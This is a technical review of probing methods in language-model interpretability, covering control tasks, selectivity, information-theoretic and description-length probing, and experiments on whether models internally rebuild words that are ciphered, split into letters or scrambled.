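Hewitt and Liang introduced the standard check for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on ELMo, an older, non-transformer language model, to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Then they trained the same probes on a control task, in which each distinct word was randomly assigned one of the 45 labels and kept it throughout, so "dog" might always count as a verb. ELMo cannot have learned such a rule, so the probe has to memorise it word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

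A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo, since it did nearly as well on the random labels. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

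Selectivity is useful for parts of speech because the real labels follow patterns. Nouns share features in ELMo's hidden states, so a probe can learn a few rules that cover most words. The key of a random word substitution has no such pattern because it gives each word one arbitrary label, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do. In the 30-word example, the probe scores 100% on both the true key and a random key, so its selectivity is zero.

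That zero is not evidence against decoding either, because selectivity would be zero whether the model deciphered everything or nothing. Even if the model had fully recovered the word, so that its state at "harbour" was identical to its usual state for "machine", a probe could still learn to label that state "rabbit".

The comparison becomes informative when there are many words and the labels follow a pattern in the plaintext but not in the ciphertext. With 10,000 ciphered words, a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can no longer fit every assignment of "alive" and "not alive" to them. If the probe fits the true labels much better than random ones, the hidden states probably group the words by their plaintext meaning, or at least by the kind of sentence they occur in.

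A control task also has to test for the specific shortcut suspected. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from written-out reasoning will lead to the right answer. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC (the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) was on average 0.284 higher with real labels than with shuffled ones for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.263 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B. A cipher experiment needs the same precaution if, say, "machine" is usually the third word of the sentence.

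### Holding out whole words

An ordinary classifier will always fail if we guard against memorisation by training it on 20 ciphered words and testing it on the other ten. If "rabbit" is one of the ten, the classifier has no examples of it, and training only pushes the score for "rabbit" down. It gets every test word wrong even if the model has recovered all of them perfectly. When the training and test sets share the same words, the same classifier scores 100%, again regardless of what the model has done.

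A readout can work on a new word only if its output doesn't depend on having seen that word's label in training. It could predict a property such as "alive", because that label also applies to other words. Another option is to fit a linear map from ciphertext states to the corresponding plaintext states, then check whether it maps "enoovg" closer to "rabbit" than to other words. A probe could also spell the word by choosing one of 26 letters for each position.

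Letter ciphers can defeat all three. If the hidden state linearly encodes which letter is in each position, a spelling probe can learn from its training words that n stands for a and v for i. Twenty words cover most of the alphabet, so the probe could then spell words outside its training set using only the cipher letters from the model. Property labels have a similar weakness. ROT-13 turns every final "-ing" into "-vat", so a probe can learn that words ending in "-vat" tend to be verbs and classify new words the same way. A random token substitution avoids both problems because the token "harbour" gives no clue to the token it replaces.

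A plaintext-trained probe, fitted only on readable text, is a better solution because it can return "machine" without having seen any ciphered text in training. With token substitution, the result is also easy to interpret if the probe's vocabulary includes the cipher tokens. If the probe returns "harbour", the state still represents the visible token. If it returns "machine", the model has either recovered the word or guessed it from the surrounding text, and a further control is needed to tell which.

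### The information was there from the start

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole idea of limiting probes. They define what a representation R encodes about a label T as the mutual information between the two:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the representation. A real probe can only underestimate the difference, H(T) − H(T | R), so the best estimate comes from the most accurate probe, however complex. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the answer or the probe has learned the task, because the two are equivalent.

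Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the best possible probe for a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. It returns the label a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is unfamiliar. They ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, given that people learn words partly by memorising them. That objection is fair for the study of language, but in a cipher experiment the lookup table is the cipher key. It deciphers all 30 words without using a hidden state, so a probe that works the same way gives no evidence about the model.

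Their definition has an awkward consequence for anyone who hopes to find the layer where decoding happens. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, says that computing on data cannot add information about something else. A model calculates all its hidden states from the ciphertext C, so for every layer ℓ

I(T; R_ℓ) ≤ I(T; C)

If the 30 plaintext words are equally common, H(T) is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits. With a fixed one-to-one key, the ciphertext determines the plaintext, so it already contains all 4.9 bits, and no later layer can contain more. The knowledge of ROT-13 that the model gained in training adds no information about which word this text contains, because that knowledge is in the weights, which are the same for every text.

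The limit applies to the prompt as a whole. At a single position, information can increase from layer to layer because attention brings it in from other positions. The embedding of "var" represents only three cipher letters, while a later state at the same position may contain all seven. A rise in a probe's accuracy at "var" might therefore come from gathering the letters rather than deciphering them.

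Later layers don't lose the information either. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different inputs to a transformer language model produce different hidden states, both at the start of training and throughout it. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs the exact input text from hidden states. For a ciphered prompt, it would return the ciphertext, "znpuvar", and reversing the cipher would then give the plaintext. So if decoding only requires that the plaintext be computable from the hidden states, almost every model decodes every reversible cipher. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the difficulty as computing the input efficiently, since the hidden states already determine a single correct one.

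Pimentel and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their own measure. They argue that probing with perfect probes would teach us only about language and nothing about the network. Their experiments also show that real probes are far from perfect. They probed the hidden states of multilingual BERT, an early transformer, for parts of speech in 11 languages, and compared them with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. In English, the BERT states left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText vectors left 0.39. In Turkish, the figures were 0.36 and 0.23, which would suggest that BERT's states contained less information than the word alone. Their theory rules that out, so they attribute the result to the probes having too little training data to extract everything. They urge researchers to study how easily information can be extracted instead of how much there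 is.

### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at full cost. Both sides then train the same probe on this block and use its predictions to compress the next one, train again on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With K possible labels, the total length in bits is

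L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | its hidden states)

where p comes from the probe trained on the earlier blocks. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states, the probe learns it early and the rest of the message is short.

This measure corrected a misleading accuracy result on ELMo's embedding layer. A probe there scored 93.7% on parts of speech and 96.3% on the control task, so accuracy alone would suggest that the random labels were better encoded. But the real labels took only 173 kilobits to transmit, compared with 302 for the random ones. One layer up, the gap was much wider, at 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones.

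Description length cannot distinguish the true key of a random substitution from a false one, because both are equally hard to learn, but it can measure how much information the key contains. Specifying one of the 30! possible keys takes log₂(30!), or about 108 bits, and a probe trained on ciphertext has to get those bits from its labels. Training on plaintext provides none of them, so if a plaintext-trained probe correctly names ciphered words that could not be guessed from context, the model must have supplied the key.

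Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages as their main example. An intercepted message contains the enemy's plans in the sense of ordinary information theory, since unlimited computation could extract them. To someone who cannot break the code, the message is useless. Their definition therefore depends on a family V of prediction methods that the observer can use:

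I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the smallest average of −log f[x](y) that any method f in V can achieve, where f[x](y) is the probability f gives to the correct answer y after seeing x. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the method does not see x. The usable information X gives about Y is the difference, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X). If V contains every possible method, this difference equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so decrypting a message can create usable information.

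This seems the best way to settle the dispute for ciphers, because it makes the choice of readout explicit. If V is the set of all linear probes and the 30 ciphered words are single tokens, the usable information is already the full 4.9 bits at the embedding layer, since V contains a probe for every key. No later layer can improve on that, even in a model that deciphers perfectly. If V instead contains only one plaintext-trained probe and the option of ignoring the input, the usable information at the embedding layer is about zero, because nothing in the probe maps "harbour" to "machine". It can rise to as much as 4.9 bits in later layers if the model recovers the words there. The probe's access to the key therefore needs to be limited, and making the probe small does not do that.

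### Controls and what they rule out

Researchers can't always avoid training the probe on ciphertext, and even a probe trained on plaintext may respond to the model's guess from context. A good control leaves a suspected shortcut in place but makes it impossible for the model to decipher the word. If the probe does just as well under the control, the shortcut is enough to explain the original result.

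| Control | What the researcher does | What a much lower score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-layer baseline | Train the same probe on the ciphertext's input embeddings | The probe recognised the tokens and looked up their labels |
| Random key | Keep the hidden states and give each ciphered word an arbitrary label | The probe memorised a list of pairs |
| Irreversible cipher | Replace each word with a new random token every time it occurs | The answer came from context or format, since no key exists |
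| Cipher the model cannot read | Use an equally regular cipher that the model fails to decipher | The probe worked out the cipher from its training labels |
| Untrained network | Give the same architecture random weights | The architecture alone passes on the ciphertext in a form that the probe can label |
| Target word removed | Leave a blank where the ciphered word was | The model or the probe guessed the word from the rest of the sentence |
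| Classifier on the visible text | Train on the characters or words of the ciphertext, without hidden states | Patterns in the text give away the label |

It is easy to make the embedding-layer baseline too weak. For "znpuvar", a probe given only the embedding of "var" lacks four of the seven letters, so almost any later layer will beat it. A fair baseline must include the embeddings of all three pieces in order. The random key is uninformative when every word has its own label, as the 30-word example showed.

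The most direct test of whether the probe does the deciphering is probably a cipher that the model cannot read, but finding one takes some care. ROT-13 and a randomly shuffled alphabet are equally regular, but a model is much more likely to know ROT-13. If a probe trained on ciphertext does equally well on both, its success is not evidence that the model knows ROT-13. The two ciphers should produce about the same number of tokens per word, since otherwise one may be harder to read for reasons unrelated to the key. This control could also underestimate what the model does, because a model that fails to write out the plaintext may still have deciphered part of it internally.

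For a probe trained only on plaintext, the most important control is to remove the target word from the sentence, which shows whether the context alone is enough to recover it. An irreversible cipher tests for the same problem across a whole text and also reproduces the disruption that a reversible cipher causes.

### When the visible text is enough

Classifiers without access to hidden states can perform surprisingly well compared with probes. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes for a text's authorship with four such baselines: counts of short letter sequences, counts of words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and the average input embedding. All of them are tested on groups of texts held out from training.

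A fixed letter cipher preserves patterns in the text. ROT-13 turns every "ing" into "vat", so a classifier that counts letter sequences has the same information as it would in English. If a code substitutes "harbour" for another word, a classifier that counts words can learn that "harbour" occurs in harmful requests without knowing which word it replaced. A probe that learns to detect harmful content from labelled ciphertext may also be using such patterns. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a sensible minimum by counting a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a classifier trained on the text and always guessing the most common label.

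Some probes fail that test. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had language models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the conclusions were correct. A classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format, did better. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC was 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, so their errors were visible in the text. The gap was wider in *Before the Choice* (2026), where a probe for an intermediate step in a graph problem scored 0.020 and a baseline using seven features of the text and the model's observed choice scored 0.195. But the paper also warns that the probe's failure doesn't prove the model had no internal representation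 of the step.

A second experiment by Villuri and colleagues shows how to test for guessing. They gave a small model some premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered yes all 1,200 times, yet a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of about 0.96. When they removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.82, so much of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded alone. For invalid conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, a probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so those cases are much better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises. A cipher experiment could do the same with sentences like "Is a znpuvar alive?", where a probe should be close to chance once the ciphered word is removed.

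A probe that beats a text classifier doesn't show that the text lacks the information. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which compares probes for upcoming story events with classifiers on text embeddings, states this limit and claims an advantage only over the text representations it tested. The data-processing inequality rules out any stronger claim. For ROT-13 text, a classifier with a built-in decoder would match or beat any probe, so the baseline should be able to learn from the ciphertext but should not be given the key.

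### Stronger probes and untrained networks

More powerful probes can find information that a linear probe misses, but they can also calculate answers that the model has not. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small four-layer transformers on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578. Some of these models read each number as a single token and wrote the result one digit at a time, starting with the units. At the equals sign, such a model has to produce only the 8, and linear probes found little sign of the other two digits. A probe with a hidden layer of 64 units did find them above chance in two of the middle layers, but not in the last. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that this probe was partly doing the addition itself, which is plausible because the state contained both numbers. A strong probe could likewise decipher "znpuvar"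 even if the model had not.

Their results also show that a linear probe alone can miss information that a larger probe can read. Other models in the experiment had to write the whole result as one token, so they had to work out all three digits at once. In one group of these models, the linear probe read the units digit poorly and the larger probe did much better. A linear probe could similarly miss a word that the model has deciphered.

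Another check is to run the probe on an untrained network, which cannot have learned any cipher. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that linear probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 on a network trained to design molecules and 0.581 on a copy with random weights. Only the trained network could produce useful molecules, so training had taught it something that the probes did not detect.

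Language models show a similar but weaker effect. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for three models with random weights, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 after training. The random versions beat chance because similar input embeddings remain similar after passing through random layers. These layers also preserve the identity of "harbour", which is all a probe needs to look up its label. A ciphertext-trained probe could therefore score close to 100% on an untrained network.

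Randomising the whole model, including its embeddings, removes everything it learned, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers isolates what those layers add. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the second approach with a small language model, and compares it with 100 randomised copies instead of one to show how much the result depends on chance. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi study image networks. A random network differs from a trained one in many ways, so they copy one property of the trained weights at a time into the random network to see which of them accounts for the difference.

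A trained layer can also have learned something even when a probe scores about the same on it as on an untrained network. In the part-of-speech experiment, Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors. But selectivity was 31.4 points for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. A test that gives each ciphered word one label has no such second measure, so similar accuracy on an untrained network leaves open whether the model deciphered anything.

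## Do models rebuild words that have been split into letters or scrambled?

Experiments show fairly clearly that language models internally rebuild many words whose letters have been separated or jumbled. In these experiments, researchers look for the rebuilt word with a readout that they never fitted to altered text, so the readout cannot have memorised the answers. A model needs no key to read such words, because all the letters are still there and its training data contains plenty of typos and spelled-out words. It is less clear how many of these words models rebuild, and how much they depend on the rebuilt words.

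### Reading "machine" one letter at a time

A tokenizer normally turns "machine" into one token, but a researcher can bypass it and give the model seven tokens, one for each letter. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with three open-weight models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B). Each model answered four sets of multiple-choice questions (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA) twice, once with the questions in normal tokens and once with them split into letters.

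To find whole words, they scored the hidden state at each letter against the model's input embeddings and kept the five best matches. Their recovery score for layer ℓ is

R_ℓ = |T ∩ P_ℓ| / |T|

where T is the set of distinct tokens in the normal version of the question, and P_ℓ is the set of all vocabulary entries that made the top five at any letter. If a question has 20 distinct tokens and 15 of them turn up in P_ℓ, the score is 75%. Taking each model's best layer, the scores ranged from 51.1% for Qwen on CommonsenseQA to 96.8% for Gemma on ARC-Easy.

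Gemma recovered most of the words in its early layers and kept them, while Llama recovered only about a quarter early on and most of the rest in a sharp rise in the middle to late layers. Each model's recovery curve looked much the same on all four question sets, and it kept its shape when Yang and colleagues split the words at random into longer pieces instead of single letters.

### How generous is the recovery score?

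A word counts as recovered if it appears among the guesses for any position in the question. With five guesses per letter, a 400-character question allows up to 2,000 guesses. If these were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 entries, any given word would have only a 1% chance of being among them, so luck alone can't explain the results.

The guesses are not random, though. While reading a question about natural gas, a model might well rank "gas", "energy" and "the" near the top at many positions, whether or not it has assembled those words from their letters. It may also predict a word before reading it, such as "of" after "What is the capital". This is a particular risk with Gemma because it uses the same matrix for input and output, so the readout also picks up predictions. Some tokens, such as question marks, are the same in both versions and need no recovery.

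In an appendix, Yang and colleagues count a word only if it is among the top five guesses at one of its own letters. This allows at most 30 guesses for "France" instead of 2,000. The scores were slightly lower, but the order of the models and the shapes of their curves stayed the same, so most of the hits seem to come from the word's own letters. Even under this rule, the model could guess "France" at the letter "F" from the topic and that single letter.

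Yang and colleagues also varied the number of guesses per letter from 1 to 20. More guesses raised the scores, but recovery began and levelled off at about the same layers, so the layer estimates are more reliable than the scores.

Recovery also varied with word length, which the averages don't show. Qwen recovered 86% of two-letter tokens but 39% of those with five or more letters. Llama's rate fell from 89% to 72%, while Gemma's stayed between 82% and 91%. Yang and colleagues suggest that long tokens are harder because the model must combine information from more positions. Pooling may widen the gap, since many short tokens are common words like "of" and "is" that could easily appear in the readout for other reasons. The words that decide the answer to a question are mostly longer, so Qwen's average probably overstates how much of the relevant content the readout found.

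### Recovery and lost accuracy

If models depend on recovered words, those that recover more should lose less accuracy when their input is split into letters. The table gives the accuracy loss in percentage points and the recovery score in percent.

| Question set | Gemma: loss | Gemma: recovery | Qwen: loss | Qwen: recovery | Llama: loss | Llama: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 3.5 | 96.8 | 2.3 | 53.8 | 35.8 | 69.9 |
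| ARC-Challenge | 4.0 | 96.6 | 4.0 | 55.4 | 33.8 | 71.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5.9 | 96.4 | 9.1 | 51.1 | 33.4 | 55.9 |
| OpenbookQA | 7.8 | 95.7 | 8.2 | 51.6 | 30.8 | 58.6 |

A model can recover a good share of the words and still be unable to answer, so the score does not rank the models by robustness. On ARC-Easy, Llama recovers more words than Qwen but loses over 15 times as many points. Mistral-7B, which Yang and colleagues tested separately, is a more extreme case. It recovered words roughly as well as Qwen, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about the same as guessing among four options.

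Timing may explain part of the mismatch. The table uses each model's best layer, and Llama's comes late, perhaps after the layers that compute the answer. The readout may also undercount Qwen's words. Qwen2.5-7B has separate input and output matrices, and its middle layers may represent words in a way that poorly matches the input embeddings.

Within each family, models with stronger recovery in the early layers had smaller losses. On ARC-Easy, the Qwen models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 24.5, 6.7 and 2.3 points, and the Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters lost 33.7 and 3.5 points. But larger models are better at most tasks, and five models are too few to separate the effect of recovery from that of size.

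### A stricter test at the end of the word

*From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) had already applied a stricter test. It took words that are normally a single token, split each one at random into two to five pieces, and compared only the hidden state at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. A word passed only if it was the best match in the whole vocabulary. In Llama 2 7B, more than 80% of the words passed at the best layer, around the 15th of 32. About 40% passed when the word contained a typo (two neighbouring letters swapped, one deleted or one added).

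This is good evidence of recovery, because the readout produces only one guess at one position and was not fitted to split words. Guessing from context explains little of the result, since the rates were only slightly lower when Kaplan and colleagues left out the 100 tokens before each word.

Another of their experiments suggests that models treat a finished word differently from a string of familiar pieces. They made nonsense words by shuffling pieces between real ones, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish nonsense words from real words using the hidden state. Its accuracy was 89% at the last piece, but only 61% at the second-to-last piece of longer words.

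Words that normally take several tokens have no single embedding to compare with the hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues therefore used Patchscopes, inserting the hidden state from the word's last token into a second run of the model and prompting it to repeat the word. This worked for 64% of words at the best layers and failed at every layer for 22.6%. These figures are weaker evidence of recovery, because the model may assemble some of the words during the second run.

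### Removing the word

To test whether the model uses a recovered word, a researcher can remove it from the hidden state and see whether the model's answers get worse. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes such a method, together with the controls it needs. If the vector w stands for the word, removing it means subtracting the part of the hidden state h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

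In the earlier toy model, "machine" has the vector (1, 1) and the hidden state is (2, 1). The formula subtracts 1.5 from both numbers in the hidden state, leaving (0.5, −0.5). The score for "machine" drops from 3 to 0, and no smaller change to the state would bring it to 0.

Yang and colleagues removed each word's direction at all of its letters, in every layer from a chosen starting layer onward. Starting early substantially lowered accuracy for all three models on all four question sets. Starting later lowered it less, and starting very late had almost no effect. They conclude that the models depend on the recovered words in the early layers but no longer do by the later ones. In Llama, starting early greatly reduced accuracy even though the early layers had recovered only a quarter of the words. Starting after the later rise in recovery had little effect.

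This pattern is what one would expect if the models used the words, but the details of the intervention leave some doubt. The published formula omits the division by ‖w‖²:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

This removes the word only if w has length 1, and Yang and colleagues do not state that they normalised the vectors. For any other length, the formula multiplies the word's score by 1 − ‖w‖² instead of setting it to zero. In the toy model, the result is (−1, −2), which gives "machine" a score of −3. Applying the formula again in the next layer would restore the original state.

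*How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found that median embedding lengths in Qwen3.8-27B range from 0.78 for very rare tokens to 1.11 for fairly common ones. Applying the step once would leave 39% of the word's score at a length of 0.78, while at 1.11 it would leave 23% with the sign reversed. Repeating the step in every layer would soon shrink both, so omitting the normalisation may not matter much for vectors of roughly this length. For vectors longer than about 1.41, each repetition would make the component larger. The measured lengths are for input embeddings in a different model, and Yang and colleagues may have normalised their vectors in the code.

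The vectors they removed also come from the output layer, whereas their recovery score uses the input embeddings. The two are identical in Gemma but differ in Qwen2.5-7B, so in Qwen the intervention removes a different direction from the one the readout used to find the word.

A bigger gap is that the experiment has no control that removes random directions. Any disturbance of the hidden states could lower accuracy, and starting early disturbs more layers than starting late. Accuracy might therefore improve with later starts even if the removed directions had nothing to do with the words. *Amnesic Probing* removes the same number of random directions for comparison. If this lowers accuracy as much as removing the chosen directions, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the property being tested.

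When removing a single word, a random direction would be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical random direction captures only about 1/64 of a hidden state's length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control would make a change of equal size in an unrelated direction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes a further check, which is to explicitly give the model the removed information. If performance doesn't return to near its original level, the removal probably damaged something else.

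### Removal with a random comparison

Kaplan and colleagues did include a random comparison. They intervened on the updates, the vectors that the feed-forward networks add to the hidden state, rather than removing a direction from the hidden state itself. At the last piece of each word, they left out the updates that matched the whole word, which they found in about 5% of layers. For words like "eating", split into "eat" and "ing", this reduced the readout's success rate from 85% to 18%. Leaving out the same number of random updates had little or no effect. On its own this result is nearly circular, because the same kind of readout had picked out the updates they removed.

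Their next test is more convincing because it measures the model's answers. They asked for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two, and the model got 88% right. When they removed the updates that matched the country's name, accuracy fell to 41%. Removing the same number of random updates lowered it only to 74%. So about 14 of the 47 lost points could come from disturbing the network in any way, and the other 33 appear to be specific to the country. The updates may carry facts about the country as well as its name, so some of those 33 points may reflect the loss of those facts rather than of the rebuilt word. Even so, this is probably the best evidence that a model uses a word it has put back together.

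The random comparison can also overturn a result. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) looked for the parts of a model that repair typos. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", with a stray letter or digit inserted into an important word of the definition. Tsuji and colleagues selected the neurons (single units of the feed-forward networks) and attention heads (the parallel units of each attention layer) that behaved most differently on text with typos. To control for the extra tokens that typos create, they also compared the typos with correctly spelled text split into equally many tokens. They then switched off the selected neurons and heads.

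In the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, switching off the "typo heads" lowered accuracy on text with typos from 95% to 67%. Switching off equally many random heads lowered it further, to 33%, so the first drop is not strong evidence that the typo heads specialize in repairing typos. The evidence for the "typo neurons" is stronger. In Gemma 2 2B, switching them off lowered accuracy on typos from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons left it almost unchanged, at 87%. But switching off the typo neurons also lowered accuracy on correctly spelled text, from 100% to 84%, so they evidently do more than repair typos.

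Even a well-controlled removal shows only that the model's answer depends on what was removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts removal with activation patching, which inserts part of the hidden state from another run and tests whether that part is enough to produce the behaviour. If replacing the rebuilt "France" with "Germany", as Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", changed the answer to fit "Germany", that would be stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because random damage is unlikely to produce that specific answer. Yang and colleagues did not report such a swap.

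### Blocking attention between the letters

Yang and colleagues also tried to stop the model from assembling the word. Only attention combines information across positions, so they set the attention scores between letters of the same word to minus infinity, which makes those attention weights zero. They did not change attention to the rest of the text.

Blocking this attention from the early layers onward lowered accuracy substantially, while blocking it only in later layers lowered it much less. Blocking it in just the first five layers reduced the recovery score in every model. Kaplan and colleagues saw a matching pattern in two-token words without intervening on the model. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first, and this attention then fell by up to 90%.

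When Yang and colleagues asked the model for the capital of France with "France" split into letters, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. After they blocked attention among the six letters, "Paris" fell to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. All three are capitals, so the model could evidently still process the request for a capital, but it had lost most of the information about which country was meant. "Paris" may have stayed on top because later positions could still attend to each letter separately.

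This is a single example, and Yang and colleagues don't report a control that blocked as many links between letters of different words. The experiment shows that the model has to combine the letters early on, but not that it recovers the representation it uses for the ordinary token "France". A model would need to combine the letters even if it represented France in some other form.

### Scrambled words

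A model can't recover a scrambled word just by combining its letters, because they are in the wrong order. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied how models cope with words like "relatinioshp", in which the first and last letters stay in place. They used 7,556 samples from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension passages, each containing a target word of at least ten letters that is normally a single token. They varied how many of the word's inner letters were scrambled and how many of the surrounding words were replaced with underscores, each at five levels from none to all. The main experiments ran all 25 combinations on Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters.

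The semantic reconstruction score is the cosine similarity, at each layer, between the hidden state at the last piece of the scrambled word and the hidden state at the original word. For an unscrambled word, the score is close to 1, as expected. For scrambled words, the two states were unrelated at the input and became more similar in later layers. The final score was almost 1 when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but only about 0.5 when all of them were.

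The 70B model behaved differently on heavily scrambled words, whose scores fell again in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger model reinterprets such a word as an unrelated one instead of forcing a match with the original. Alternatively, the last layers may mainly prepare to predict the next token, so the score there compares two predictions as much as two words. It could then fall because the model expects a different continuation after a strange string, even if it had recognised the word a few layers earlier.

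Wang and colleagues checked the score against the models' behaviour. For each word, they compared pairs of scrambling levels and counted how often the level with the lower final score also changed the model's completions more. When the two levels were far apart, it nearly always did. The check is not fully independent of the score, because a model computes its predictions from its final hidden states, and similar states usually lead to similar predictions. The check supports using the score to rank levels of scrambling, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.5 means a word is half recovered.

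They also found that the last piece of a word attends more to the word's own pieces as scrambling increases, and that much of this attention comes from particular heads. Some of the increase may occur because a scrambled word has several tokens to attend to, while an intact target word has only one.

Wang and colleagues seem to disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about the role of the feed-forward networks. In the 1B model, attention raised the score early on, whereas the output of the feed-forward networks often lowered it slightly. Both findings could be right, because Kaplan and colleagues found matching updates in only a few layers for each word, and an average over thousands of words could easily hide them.

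### What would two unrelated words score?

The score of 0.5, like any cosine similarity between hidden states, should be compared with a baseline, such as the score for "relatinioshp" and an unrelated word like "temperature". Wang and colleagues do not report a baseline, and other studies show that baselines vary enormously.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of hidden states. In six representative models it ranged from 0.86 for a small BLOOM model to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B and others, so 0.5 would be remarkably low by that standard. However, they did not test any Llama models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) measured the average cosine between the last positions of different prompts and found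 about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and about 0.8 for Pythia.

The right baseline for Wang and colleagues' experiment is probably above 0.2, because their two words occur in the same sentence. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* notes that states from the same prompt should be more alike, since the same tokens influence them. That paper also leaves out the last layer, where the final score of 0.5 comes from. The baseline may also change with depth. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that in most of its Llama models the similarity between words increases again towards the last layers, so part of the rise Wang and colleagues saw might have occurred for any pair of words. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between any two tokens.

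A simple correction shows how much the baseline matters. If unrelated words score b, then a score s covers this share of the distance between unrelated and identical:

(s − b) / (1 − b)

For s = 0.5, the result is 0.375 if b is 0.2, about 0.17 if b is 0.4, and zero if b is 0.5. Fully scrambled words might therefore be more than a third of the way to recovery or not recovered at all. The finding for lightly scrambled words is much more reliable because they scored nearly 1 at the same layer where fully scrambled words scored 0.5, and a baseline common to both cannot produce that difference.

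### How much does context help?

Wang and colleagues found that replacing the words around a target word with underscores hardly changed the scores, even when the target was fully scrambled. Scores dropped only slightly when no context remained. They conclude that models rely on the letters and, unlike human readers, don't turn to context when the letters become hard to use.

The score may not show this well. If both states come from the same sentence, the context affects both in similar ways, so much of its influence cancels out in the comparison. When every other word is an underscore, the model might also predict another underscore after either version of the word, which would keep the final states similar whether or not it had recognised the word.

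Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that context is usually enough to tell apart words that differ only in the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". They hid one such word in each of about 2.55 million sentences from the British National Corpus and had BERT choose between the candidates. BERT chose correctly 96.58% of the time, and 97.01% when they ignored the order of all the letters, which also made "listen" and "silent" indistinguishable. A few pairs were much harder, and BERT recognised "spectre" as opposed to "sceptre" in only 39.1% of cases.

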